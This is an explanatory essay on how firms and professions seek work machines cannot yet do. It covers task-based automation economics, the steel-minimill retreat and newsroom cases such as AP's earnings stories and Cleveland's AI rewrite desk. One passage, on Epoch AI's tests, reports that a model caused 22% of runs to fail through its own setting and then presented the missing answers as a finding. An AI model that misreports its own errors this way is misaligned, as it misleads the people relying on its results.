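# How firms and professions move to work that machines cannot yet do, and how long that work stays safe

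## Tasks, jobs and the moving limit of what machines can do

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. It usually takes over only part of a trade, so firms and professional bodies have to decide what to do with the people and skills they still have. Many move toward a safe niche, meaning work they believe machines will remain unable to do. Others race, meaning they try to hold the old market by improving the old method. Newsrooms, translators and illustrators have all looked for safe niches as AI systems became able to write, translate and draw. How well the strategy works depends on how long the niche stays safe, and judging that requires some care about what a machine has taken over and when.

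### Why economists count tasks

A task is a unit of work within a job, such as drafting an article or checking a translated page. Economists who study automation mostly analyse tasks, because a job can keep its name while its contents change, and a count of job titles would miss the change. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that bank tellers moved from handling cash to serving customers, and radiologists from reading films to planning interventions.

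Suppose a contact in the planning office tells a reporter on a local paper that the bus depot is going to close. She decides the tip is worth a day's work and persuades her editor to agree. She looks up the council's budget, arranges two interviews, drives to the depot, photographs it and talks to the drivers. She then goes through her notes and recordings for usable facts, drafts 600 words, cuts them to 450 and corrects the copy. Before going home, she answers some readers' emails. O*NET OnLine's *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*, the US Labor Department's profile of the occupation, lists 30 tasks that include nearly everything she did.

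There is no good answer to whether AI can do her job as a whole, but the question can be answered for each task. A language model can transcribe the recordings, search the budget, and draft, cut and correct the story, all within minutes. It can't drive to the depot, and the contact in the planning office rang her because he has known her for six years.

In the economists' model, a firm similarly compares the cost of using a person or a machine for each task and picks the cheaper. People and machines are therefore substitutes within a task, but complements across tasks because the firm needs every task done before it has anything to sell. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the example of a car plant, where cheap welding is no help if nobody installs the brakes. As machines get cheaper or better, firms move tasks to them one at a time, and the tasks left to people remain necessary.

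The effect on workers is less certain. They lose the tasks that move to machines, but lower costs can raise sales, and new technology also creates tasks that nobody did before. The worst case for them is what Daron Acemoglu and co-authors call "so-so automation", where the machine is only slightly better than the person. The firm still saves a little by switching and the workers still lose the task, but output hardly rises to make up for it. The basic model also leaves out the transition, which matters for anyone trying to reposition. It compares the economy before and after a change, and assumes that displaced workers move straight into other work. Real workers spend time unemployed or find that their skills don't fit.

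### The automation frontier

The automation frontier is the boundary, at a given date, between tasks that machines can do to a usable standard and tasks that they cannot. Economists used to place it between routine tasks, which a programmer could write down as explicit rules, and non-routine tasks, such as writing a news story. Language models learn implicit rules from very large bodies of text, so the frontier no longer falls between routine and non-routine work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest sorting tasks into simple and complex ones instead, based on how much knowledge a task takes, how clear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs.

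The frontier of what machines can do is uneven wherever one draws it, and researchers call it "jagged". The term comes from a field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the experiment found that AI improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A model may also do a hard task and fail an easy one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GAIA, a set of questions that are conceptually simple for people, was released in 2023, human respondents scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. So the difficulty of a task for a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for a machine. This makes it harder for a profession to choose a niche, because its members' own sense of what is hard is the guide most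 readily available to them.

The limit of what machines can do also moves. When GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, was released in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, the leading models had passed the experts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, with experts translating the problems into formal notation and the computers running for days. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, working in ordinary language within the human time limit. After reviewing a number of such cases, Margondai and colleagues estimate that models usually take one to two years to go from well below expert level to expert level or better. They limit this estimate to bounded tasks with answers that someone can check, and there is no comparable figure for work such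 as cultivating a source.

The kinds of mistakes machines make also change. In April 2026, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) still listed counting and spatial reasoning among the things that leading systems sometimes got wrong. By November, Ethan Mollick (2026) was writing in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weak spots of Anthropic's newest model were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", and that this made them harder to describe.

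### Feasible, adopted, displaced

"A machine can do it now" may refer to any of three stages of automation. A task is feasible when a machine can do it to a usable standard, adopted when buyers use the machine for it at scale, and displaced when human pay or hours for the task fall. A task can be feasible for years without being adopted.

AI can diagnose patients from written cases, at least in tests, but it is little used for this in practice. In 2025, Nori and colleagues tested an AI system on 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It got 80 to 85.5% of them right, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. As Margondai and colleagues note, the comparison was tilted in the machine's favor, because the cases were extreme and the physicians, all generalists, could not use a search engine or consult colleagues. Even a win in a fair comparison would not by itself have shifted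 the task to machines, because a licensed doctor normally has to make the diagnosis and take responsibility for it.

Accountancy went the other way. Firms adopted calculating machines, punch cards, mainframes, databases and spreadsheets over a century, and the number of accountants kept going up. The technology analyst Benedict Evans tells this story in *Predicting AI job exposure* (2026). With VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, accountants in the late 1970s did month-long projects in a few days. Cheaper analysis meant that clients wanted more of it, and after a while they wanted different kinds. (Regulation helped too. New reporting rules set off one surge of hiring, so automation can't take all the credit.)

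The clearest early signs of displacement come from online freelance markets. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand there for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50%. Studies of the wider labour market in Denmark found effects smaller than 1%. These findings can both be true because a client on a freelance platform can switch to a machine between orders, sooner than an employer with staff on contracts could.

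### What an exposure score measures

Much of the public argument about AI and work relies on exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job's work AI could do or assist. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) explains the best-known method, developed by Eloundou and colleagues. Human annotators and GPT-4 assess whether AI would halve the time each of an occupation's tasks takes without hurting quality. The occupation's score is the average of these answers. In the simplest version, if 12 of a reporter's 30 tasks meet the test, the score is 12/30, or 0.4. Using this method, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%.

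A score of 0.4 describes what is feasible, and does not mean that four in ten reporters will lose their jobs, or that any will. Actual use has fallen well short of what is feasible in several occupations, and law, cost and habit all affect how far and how fast buyers adopt the technology.

Averaging also discards information about the order of tasks. If the reporter's exposed tasks come in a row (transcribing, drafting, cutting, correcting), the newspaper can hand a whole afternoon's work to a machine. If they are scattered through the day and each has to wait for something only she can do, the saving is much smaller, though the score is still 0.4. Her pay may depend more on the tasks that remain. Wages tend to rise if those tasks take more expertise than the old mix did, because fewer people can do the job, and tend to fall if they take less.

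Murugan and colleagues found that the rate of AI use is about 19 percentage points higher in countries whose exposure scores are 0.10 higher. But the share of white-collar workers explains 91% of the variation in these national scores, so the finding may mostly reflect office workers' use of chatbots.

Evans thinks that predicting job exposure is mostly impossible, and gives two examples besides the accountants. The internet hardly changed what it took to be a good journalist, but it broke up the local monopoly on classified advertising that had been paying American journalists' salaries. No one could have predicted that from a list of a reporter's tasks. Similarly, no one scoring occupations for exposure to smartphones in 2005 would have thought of taxi drivers. These examples seriously weaken the case for using exposure to forecast headcount. They are less of a problem if exposure means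 only a rough estimate of what machines could do at some date, which is the only safe way to use the word. Some older scores, including Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimates of automation risk, are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### AI systems in late 2026

Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" an artificial general intelligence. He defines artificial general intelligence as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and he adds that using a computer is one of many tasks in most jobs.

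The usual measure of how fast this limit moves is the 50% time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019; Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

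Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most paid work. One analysis of METR's data found that the time horizon is roughly four times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. It may be shorter still outside the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

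Models still trail people in judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, used longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America reports that gains continued on work that a computer can check, such as coding. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

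Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test closer to ordinary office work, giving six models 11 tasks of its own, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best two met 65% of the standard Epoch sets for employees. The researchers count this as failure, because an editor would have sent every piece back. One model set too low a limit on the text that the systems it was testing could use, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a discovery about those systems. A later round included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and again no model met the standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

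Hong and colleagues had already removed chart-making from the test, though, because Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that task in its own office.

### When a niche counts as later automated

The period in which work counts as safe starts when a firm or professional body publicly calls it safe, or moves people into it because it believes the work is safe. The period ends when buyers use machines at scale for the same task, meaning that machines have become an ordinary way to do it in at least one sizeable market, as shown by usage figures, contracts, price lists or surveys. Pilots don't count as use at scale. Benchmark scores and vendors' demonstrations don't either, because they show only that machines can do the task.

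The test does not require pay to fall. Displacement is a separate finding because it can come long after adoption, and for the accountants it never came. The test also treats each task separately. If clients accept a machine's draft but pay a person to check it, machines have automated the drafting but not the checking. A niche that shrinks because it has lost its advertising has failed for a reason other than automation.

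The cutoff for all of this is 5 December 2026. A niche that survives to that date counts as not yet automated, but how long it has lasted matters a lot. Work that a profession first called safe in 2025 has lasted about a year, and on bounded tasks models have gone from well below experts to level with them in a year or two.

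## The strategy of moving to work machines cannot do

Firms looked for safe niches long before language models existed, and business scholars have studied how they fared. In *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, Adner and Snow (2010) studied firms that keep their old technology when a better one appears, despite the usual advice to adopt it. They divided these firms into those that race and those that retreat. Firms that retreat give up most of their old market and move the old method or skill to where the new technology is weaker or less wanted.

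### Racing and retreat

Makers of electric typewriters tried to compete with the word processor by adding spell checking, full-line erasing and a choice of fonts. Film companies tried to compete with digital cameras by introducing the Advanced Photo System, a new cartridge that gave better prints in several formats. Both products improved on earlier versions but still lost to the new technology. Adner and Snow (2018), in *A new Strategy for old Technologies*, conclude that such efforts usually only delay the old technology's replacement.

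Efforts to improve a threatened technology do sometimes work. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, a study of the whole carburettor industry over twenty years, found that firms under threat produced an unexpected burst of innovation. This "last gasp" can either beat the new technology or give firms that rely on the old one false hope. Some of the improvement may also be only apparent. In Rita McGrath's account of Snow's research, the markets that an old technology serves badly abandon it first, so its average performance seems to rise. In the same way, a translation agency's ratings will go up if its least satisfied clients have all switched to machines.

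Retreat can be rational because buyers differ in what they want, though those differences are hard to see until a new technology gives them a choice. Most people who carried pagers switched to mobile phones, but many hospitals didn't. Klein (2009) explains in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies* that the low-powered signals of one-way pagers work better around complex medical equipment and interfere with it less. Similarly, audiophiles stayed with vinyl records for the sound, and calligraphers stayed with fountain pens. A firm that knows which of its customers have reasons to prefer the old technology can keep them without having to outperform the new one overall.

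A firm may also find its niche in a different market from the one it is losing. Jet turbines took over commercial aviation, but Continental still sells piston engines for private aircraft. StorageTek lost mainstream computer storage to disk drives but found a profitable business selling magnetic tape for large data archives.

All of these cases describe firms that survived. Klein was writing in 2009, and nobody lists the firms that retreated and closed anyway, so the cases show that retreat can work, but not how often. Adner and Snow don't recommend retreat to most firms. *A new look at older technologies*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes one of their case studies, a maker of semiconductor lithography equipment that did not pursue the next generation of technology because a restructuring had left it short of resources.

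### How steelmakers gave up one product after another

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave a much less encouraging account of American steel in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). The old companies ran integrated mills, huge plants that made steel from iron ore. Their new competitors ran minimills, which melted scrap in electric furnaces. Minimill steel was cheap but at first not very good.

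Shortform's *History of Steel Innovation Shows Market Disruption* describes how minimills started in the mid-1960s with rebar, the rods that reinforce concrete and the least profitable steel product. They then moved to larger bars, rods and angle iron, and later to structural beams. As the integrated mills gave up these products, their profits rose, because they were dropping their worst business and could invest in their best, rolled sheet steel. Sheet looked safe because minimills couldn't afford the equipment to make it.

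Thin-slab casting, which arrived in 1987, casts steel much closer to its final thickness, so a mill needs far less rolling equipment. ASM International, a society of materials engineers, dates the first sheet mill of Nucor, the leading minimill company, to 1988. That mill was so successful that Nucor built a second. Nucor's big beam mill in Arkansas opened at about the same time, so the last two steps were less orderly than the usual account suggests. Sheet had stayed out of the minimills' reach for a little over twenty years after they entered the rebar market. U.S. Steel fell from third among American companies by revenue in 1955 to 227th by 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

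In Christensen's account, this could happen without anyone at the integrated mills being stupid. He made the same point about Intel in a 2004 talk, which Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014) transcribes. In the late 1990s, cheaper rivals cut Intel's share of processors for entry-level computers from 90% to 30% in 18 months. Intel was selling more expensive chips at the same time, so its gross profits improved and Wall Street was pleased. A newcomer at the bottom of a market leaves the established firm "motivated to flee rather than fight", because each move upmarket is profitable.

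Scholars disagree about how far to generalise from such cases. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), King and Baatartogtokh consulted experts on each of 77 cases from the books in which Christensen and Michael Raynor set out the theory. They looked for four elements: the established firms were steadily improving their products, the products had come to exceed customers' needs, the firms could have responded to the newcomer, and they floundered. Only seven cases (9%) had all four. In 78% of the 77 cases, the experts did not think that products had exceeded customers' needs. Requiring all four elements is a strict test, and some of the experts may have been wrong. But Christensen and Raynor had chosen these cases as examples of the theory, so one would expect most to fit.

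For steel, King and Baatartogtokh offer another explanation. While trade barriers protected the integrated companies, their managers agreed to labour contracts with expensive health care and pensions. When the barriers fell, the companies could not afford these benefits. Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, told a *Fortune* writer that he did not think anyone could have saved Bethlehem Steel.

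*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) covers all 36 of the main technologies in seven markets, rather than hand-picked cases. Entrants whose technology started out worse than the dominant one accounted for only 8% of the cases in which a new technology overtook an old one in performance, and for 25% of the cases in which a firm using the new technology overtook the market leader. So a retreating firm can end up as the steel firms did, but that is not the usual outcome.

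Data on individual steel plants from 1963 to 2002 support part of Christensen's story and complicate the rest. Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker, who summarise their research in Microeconomic Insights, found that integrated producers left exactly the product segments where they competed directly with minimills. But the old technology survived, and by 2002 integrated producers were on average as productive as minimills. The average had risen because the worst integrated plants closed, not because the survivors improved, much as in Snow's explanation of the last gasp. Steelworkers fared far worse than the technology. The industry shed about 400,000 of them between 1962 and 2005, about 75% of its workforce, although shipments in 2005 were back at the level of the early 1960s.

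The pager and sheet steel cases differ in the direction of the retreat. Sood and Tellis distinguish the primary dimension of performance, which most buyers in a market care about, from secondary dimensions, which matter to a niche. The steelmakers moved up the primary dimension to steel that was harder to make, and the minimills were moving up it behind them. Pagers survived on a secondary dimension, because hospitals wanted a weak signal and improvements to phones' main functions did not provide one. A profession that moves from easy texts to hard ones, or from routine cases to complex ones, is moving up the primary dimension, as the steelmakers did.

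### Five grounds for calling work safe

When members of a profession call part of their work safe, they usually rely on one or more of five grounds.

The oldest argument is that the work takes skill nobody can write down as rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", which is now known as Polanyi's paradox. In 2003, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used much the same idea to explain why computers were taking over routine tasks and leaving the others to people. They expected computers to help people with medical diagnosis and legal writing, but not to replace them. The theory fitted the American data well, since industries that computerised had been shifting their workers away from routine tasks.

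Firms and professions also choose work because it requires creativity or social skill. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne counted both among the bottlenecks to automation in 2013. The claim is that machines can't come up with worthwhile ideas, or can't persuade, comfort and negotiate.

Work may also require physical presence or access to sources, as the story about the bus depot did. Access depends partly on ability and partly on whom people are willing to talk to, so an AI system that can phone a source may still be refused an interview.

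Some work needs an accountable person who can sign for it, lose a licence over it or answer for it in court. And some buyers want a human to have done the work, even if they couldn't tell it from a machine's.

Unwritten skill, creativity and physical presence protect work only while machines can't match them, so an advance in AI or robotics can end that protection without anybody's consent. Accountability and buyers' wishes can protect work even from a machine that does it perfectly, until a legislature, a court, an insurer or the public changes its mind.

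### How learning from examples undercut the first ground

As Polanyi observed, experts can't explain their skill, but this no longer protects them from automation. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a language model until its output resembles what people produced. Nobody has to state the rules, and usually nobody can state them afterwards.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested how much of an expert's unspoken skill a model can recover from examples. They used real online maths lessons in which a child makes a mistake and a novice tutor replies. Earlier researchers had asked expert teachers how they would have replied, and had drawn up a three-step guide from interviews with experts. Cho and colleagues showed GPT-4o, now an old model, conversations with both the novices' and the experts' replies,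 then had it infer what the experts were doing and write a guide.

The researchers then gave groups of about 90 people with no experience of teaching maths one of the two guides and asked them to reply to children's mistakes. Replies from people with the model's guide were closer to expert quality than replies from those with the interview guide. The experts had in effect shown the model more by example than they had told the interviewers. One weakness is that GPT-4o also scored the replies, though the researchers compared its scores with ratings by eight experienced tutors.

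Philosophers and sociologists have long argued about why such knowledge is hard to put into words. Harry Collins held that the physics of riding a bicycle can be explained fully, but that people can't calculate fast enough to use it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that some knowledge is impossible to write down no matter how much computing power is available. Which view is right hardly matters to a profession choosing a niche, because a system that learns from examples can do without written rules either way.

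A model can't learn an unwritten skill without examples, so how well such skill protects a profession depends on whether the work leaves a record that someone could train a model on. Online tutoring leaves a nearly complete record, while a reporter's lunch with a contact leaves almost none. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) rates tasks by the tacit knowledge they require, using years of training and seniority as a proxy. That is a reasonable way to find skills that are hard to put into words, but it will overrate the safety of senior people who do their work in writing. Moving to a niche can even create the missing record, if everyone in the niche works through software that stores what they do.

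### The five grounds in a courtroom

A court interpreter seems to have nearly every kind of protection from automation. Suppose a Mexican witness in a Texas courtroom testifies that the defendant promised to leave *ahorita*. The word can mean this instant or some time later, and the case depends on when the defendant left. The interpreter asks the judge for permission to clarify, asks the witness which he meant, and translates the answer into English.

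Her feel for the word is the kind of knowledge Polanyi had in mind, but models trained on an enormous amount of Mexican Spanish can explain *ahorita* too. Their training data shows less of how interpreters handle live testimony, because American court transcripts usually keep only the English. Her unwritten skill therefore still gives her some protection, but it would protect her less if courts began to store recordings in both languages and let developers use them.

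Social skill gives court interpreters little protection from machines, because their codes of conduct forbid most uses of it, even with a frightened witness. An interpreter may not comfort the witness, advise him or tidy up his answers, and being creative would be a reason to remove her from the case. The social skill she can still use is mostly knowing when to interrupt. Physical presence is also weak protection, since courts already use interpreters by telephone and video. The witness may strongly prefer a human being, but the court pays the interpreter, and it cares about cost, delay and the risk of an appeal.

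Accountability, the last of the five, is much the strongest here. The interpreter has sworn to interpret accurately, and either side can challenge what she said. A machine can't take an oath, even if it gets every word right. But this protection depends on a rule that a court system could change, or could keep while having one sworn interpreter supervise machines in four courtrooms. Interpreting would then still be human work in law, but most of the paid hours would disappear. An association of interpreters that took this seriously would spend less effort on explaining how difficult the work is and more on the rules of court.

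### The argument for retreat

The argument for moving to a safe niche has four premises: machines can't do the work now, the reason they can't will last, the niche is large enough for everyone who moves there, and those people can move in time.

Professions are badly placed to judge what machines can do now. Their members trust their own sense of what is hard, and often go by a system they tried a year ago and didn't like. This problem is the easiest to fix, because anyone can run a test. A firm can give a current model fifty recent jobs, have clients compare the results with the firm's own work without knowing which is which, and repeat the test when the next model comes out.

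No such test can show whether the reason will last. Minimills really couldn't make sheet steel until one invention made it possible. A long period without progress is also weak evidence that the reason will last. Sood and Tellis found that most technologies improve in spurts, with many periods of no improvement in between. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated for so long that a rival passed it, then improved enough after almost twenty years to retake the lead.

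One defence of retreat is that the new technology doesn't always catch up. In 2003, Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging, but radiation imaging improved faster, and ultrasound ended up with specialised uses such as prenatal care. The niche also only has to last long enough to repay the cost of moving. This defence is reasonable for work protected by a law or contract, where people usually get some warning of a change, but weak for work protected only by something AI can't do yet, because AI has been gaining abilities quickly and without much notice.

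The size of the niche matters much more to a profession than to a firm. A firm that retreats to a niche gives up most of its market, but it can live well on what is left. A niche that supports one firm may be far too small for a whole profession. If 10,000 people leave a trade for a niche that can support 2,000, four in five of them will not make a living there, however safe it is from machines, and competition will push down pay for the rest. Demand can grow, as it did for accountants, but no professional body can promise its members that. Even if output recovers, jobs may not, as happened in steel.

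Some firms can't make the move at all. The experts King and Baatartogtokh consulted thought the established firms had been unable to respond to the newcomer in 39% of the cases. An old airline that wanted to copy the low-cost carriers would have needed different planes, workers, airports and gates. Technology can also change faster than people can retrain. Intel lost most of its entry-level market in less time than a master's degree often takes.

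Adner and Snow make a good case that retreat takes less learning than switching to the new technology because it uses what a firm already knows. Fujifilm survived the end of film largely by using its knowledge of chemistry to make coatings and cosmetics, while its digital cameras barely covered their costs. The argument holds only if the niche needs the old skill. An illustrator who has to find different buyers for the same drawings is much better placed than one who has to learn another trade first.

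The argument needs all four premises, so a firm should be less confident in the conclusion than in any one of them. If it gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher because the premises aren't independent. Slow progress in AI, for example, would make a niche last longer and also give people more time to reach it.

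Even a 41% chance may be worth taking, because the alternatives can be worse. Racing usually fails, and switching to the new technology means competing with firms that are better at it. A firm can also leave the market while it still has money. One of King and Baatartogtokh's experts thought Sony should have prepared to leave television displays, where it had no advantage and lost money defending its position.

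## How newsrooms moved from writing articles to gathering facts

In the summer of 2014, the Associated Press, a news agency that supplies stories to papers across the United States, began automating its reports on company earnings. Its managers promised that the software would take over a dull task and free reporters for better ones. Newsrooms have repeated the promise ever since, but the range of better work has narrowed. In 2014 it included almost everything except putting numbers into a standard story. By 2026 some newsrooms had also given machines the writing, which left gathering facts as the work still safe for reporters.

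### The automated earnings story

Listed American companies publish their results every quarter in much the same form. Business reporters at the Associated Press (AP) had time to write up about 300 of these announcements a quarter. In July 2014, AP began using Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights, to put figures from Zacks Investment Research into templates.

A template is a story with gaps, plus rules for filling them. Suppose a maker of garden tools reports a profit of 31 cents a share when analysts had expected 28. One rule compares the two figures and selects the phrase "beat expectations". Another compares this year's sales with last year's and selects "rose" or "fell". If the company lost money, the program uses a different opening. The story is ready almost as soon as the figures arrive, but it can't explain why sales rose or fell, because the database doesn't record the reasons.

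Rules also fail when they meet events nobody planned for. In July 2015, an automated AP story reported that Netflix's share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and the program did not adjust for the split. An investor's holding had actually roughly doubled in value. The program's arithmetic was right, since a price that doubles and is then divided by seven ends about 71% below where it began. But a reporter who had heard anything about Netflix that year would have questioned the figure.

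Editors read every automated story at first. By the autumn of 2014, AP was sending most of them out unread, and output rose to about 3,000 a quarter. About 2,700 of those covered results that AP had not covered before, so they replaced no one's work, and AP said that the change eliminated no jobs.

It is harder to tell whether reporters moved to better work. By AP's own estimate, automation freed about a fifth of the time they had spent covering earnings. A reporter who had spent a quarter of a 40-hour week on earnings would have gained about two hours. The estimate doesn't cover what reporters did with the time they saved.

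In 2014, reporters kept the writing that nobody could reduce to rules, such as accounts of council meetings. That work became less safe once language models could draft without rules. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) reports that Newsquest, a large British regional publisher, has created more than 30 posts for "AI-assisted reporters", who use an AI tool to draft up to 30 stories a day, then check the drafts and add to them. This is routine production in ordinary local papers, so people had kept the job of drafting routine news for roughly a decade after AP's announcement.

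### What publishers called safe in January 2026

The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, surveys news executives every year. For the January 2026 edition, it questioned 280 editors, chief executives and digital leaders in 51 countries and territories, chosen for their positions rather than at random. According to *Publishers focus on distinctiveness and trust*, Newman's own summary of the survey, the main question was how journalism could compete in the era of AI, and which kinds of work would be "more or less important for newsrooms to focus on". It received 264 answers.

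Each net score is the percentage who said "more" minus the percentage who said "less". A score of +91 means that at least 91% said "more". A score of −38 is much less decisive, because it could mean that 38% said "less" and everyone else saw no change, or that 69% said "less" and 31% said "more". The executives did not supply the last column below, which matches each choice to the grounds for calling work safe.

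| Kind of work | Net score | Likely ground of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original investigations and on-the-ground reporting | +91 | Physical presence and access to sources |
| Contextual analysis and explanation | +82 | Unwritten skill |
| Live events and other community-building | +75 | Physical presence, buyers' wishes |
| Human stories | +72 | Access, social skill |
| Fact-checking and verification | +63 | Accountability |
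| Opinion and commentary | +55 | Buyers' wishes |
| Evergreen content, such as travel guides | −32 | None |
| General news | −38 | None |
| Service journalism, such as TV listings | −42 | None |

Reporting on the ground seems safest, since a chatbot can't go to the scene or meet people in person. Human stories seem similarly safe, because they depend on people such as a grieving family agreeing to let a reporter in. Context seems much less safe, because people already use chatbots routinely to explain things. An executive who moves staff from news to analysis is moving them to harder writing, much as the steelmakers moved to steel that was harder to make. The analysis may still be worth paying for if it comes from someone who has covered the same ministry for twenty years and knows which official is bluffing, but in that case her sources protect the work far more than her prose does.

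Executives also planned to invest more in video (+79) and audio (+71). They think chatbots can easily summarise an article, while people are more likely to watch a well-made video in full. This plan relies on current AI systems being weak at distributing video as much as at producing it. But the Reuters Institute notes that new AI tools already let individuals make compelling video.

Another plan, which 76% said they would try, was to have journalists act more like online creators, as recognizable people with their own followings. This relies on readers' attachment to a person, and it may protect the journalist better than the publisher. Dave Jorgenson made the Washington Post's TikTok videos for eight years before he left to start his own company. His new channel soon overtook the Post's.

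General news scored badly because many executives expect chatbots to turn it into a commodity. News agencies can't move away from general news because it is what they sell. But an AFP bureau chief told the Reuters Institute that the agency also planned more exclusive investigations and on-the-ground reporting.

Nearly everyone is therefore moving into the same niche, and the survey doesn't estimate how many reporters it can support. An investigation may take months and produce no story. Most of the executives accept that they could lose some of their audience by being distinctive. A subscription paper can survive that more easily than one that sells advertising by the thousand views. The Reuters Institute expects a "barbell effect", in which publishers struggle if they fall between distinctive human work and cheap automated work. As an example of the automated end, it describes Velora Cycling,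 where one former editor of Cycling News oversees AI that drafts stories, chooses pictures and writes social media posts.

The survey answers also show only what executives intend. An executive can call investigations more important without hiring an investigator, and very few would say in a survey that investigations mattered less.

### The rewrite desk in Cleveland

The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, Ohio, has gone further than most newsrooms in acting on the idea that machines can take over writing but not reporting. Its newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people to 71. In October 2025 its editor, Chris Quinn, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist", who had started work by mid-January 2026. The Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes how the rewrite desk operates.

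A reporter does the interviews, collects the documents and sends her notes to the desk. The specialist uses an in-house version of ChatGPT from Advance Local, the paper's parent company, to draft the article from those notes. He and the reporter both check the draft. They need to check quotations most carefully, because the AI gets those wrong most often. It can correct a speaker's grammar or substitute a smoother phrase, and the altered quotation may look more convincing than the speaker's actual words. They can catch these changes only by comparing the draft with the notes or the recording.

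The article normally appears under the reporter's name alone. If she did little more than forward a press release or a meeting transcript, she shares the byline with the "Advance Local Express Desk". Quinn sees no need for further disclosure and compares AI to Microsoft Excel.

Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, says that reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have an extra day for reporting in the field. She cites Hannah Drown, who covers rural Lorain County, where the state has been quietly assembling farmland for industry. Drown spent the time at kitchen tables, asking families what the land meant to them. Drown told CJR that the system works well if reporters supply correct notes and do their due diligence.

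One day in five would be a large gain, several times the two hours in the AP example. But Atassi runs the experiment, and one reporter's good month on one story can't show what happens across a newsroom. She also says that the errors so far were all caught before publication, but the people who check the drafts are also the ones who would have had to notice a published error. Outsiders could test the claimed gain fairly easily by comparing bylines, the number of people interviewed and the share of stories that began outside the office, before and after January 2026.

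An earlier experiment at the paper makes the claim more believable. The newsroom had adopted AI scrapers that searched websites for possible stories, and software that helped with drafts and gave feedback on editing. The tools turned up more stories than anyone expected, and reporters typed more than ever. Because leads were now easy to find, writing was what slowed everything down, and automating it could save a lot of time.

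The critics CJR quotes all work outside Quinn's newsroom. An editor at HuffPost wrote that a newspaper editor who encourages "removing writing from reporters' workloads" should resign. The American Press Institute praised his openness but complained that he had not explained how AI made the journalism better.

A stronger objection than either is that reporters often find out what they don't know by trying to write it down. The reporter with the bus depot story may be on her third paragraph when she notices that nobody has told her who will pay for the replacement buses, so she rings the council again. If a machine writes that paragraph, it may pass over the gap so smoothly that nobody notices. Checking every sentence in the draft against the notes won't help, because the missing fact is in neither. Quinn has suggested giving the rewriting job to reporters straight out of college, to teach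 them what makes a good story. That might work if they can also send other reporters back for what is missing.

By April the paper was using AI to make videos as well as for rewriting. Mahadevan and Holan, in a newsletter from the journalism institute Poynter, describe one video in which a cartoon skyscraper with googly eyes presents local news and another in which animated versions of Quinn and a colleague chat about marriage laws. Neither video carried a disclosure. Quinn told an Axios reporter that the paper had no resources to do it any other way. The paper was therefore already using AI for video three months after executives had named video as a place to invest in response to AI.

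### Newsrooms run by AI agents

In Cleveland a person still chooses the story, reports it and checks it. A few new outlets have given most of that work to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without instructions for each one. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database that lists about 30 such outlets worldwide.

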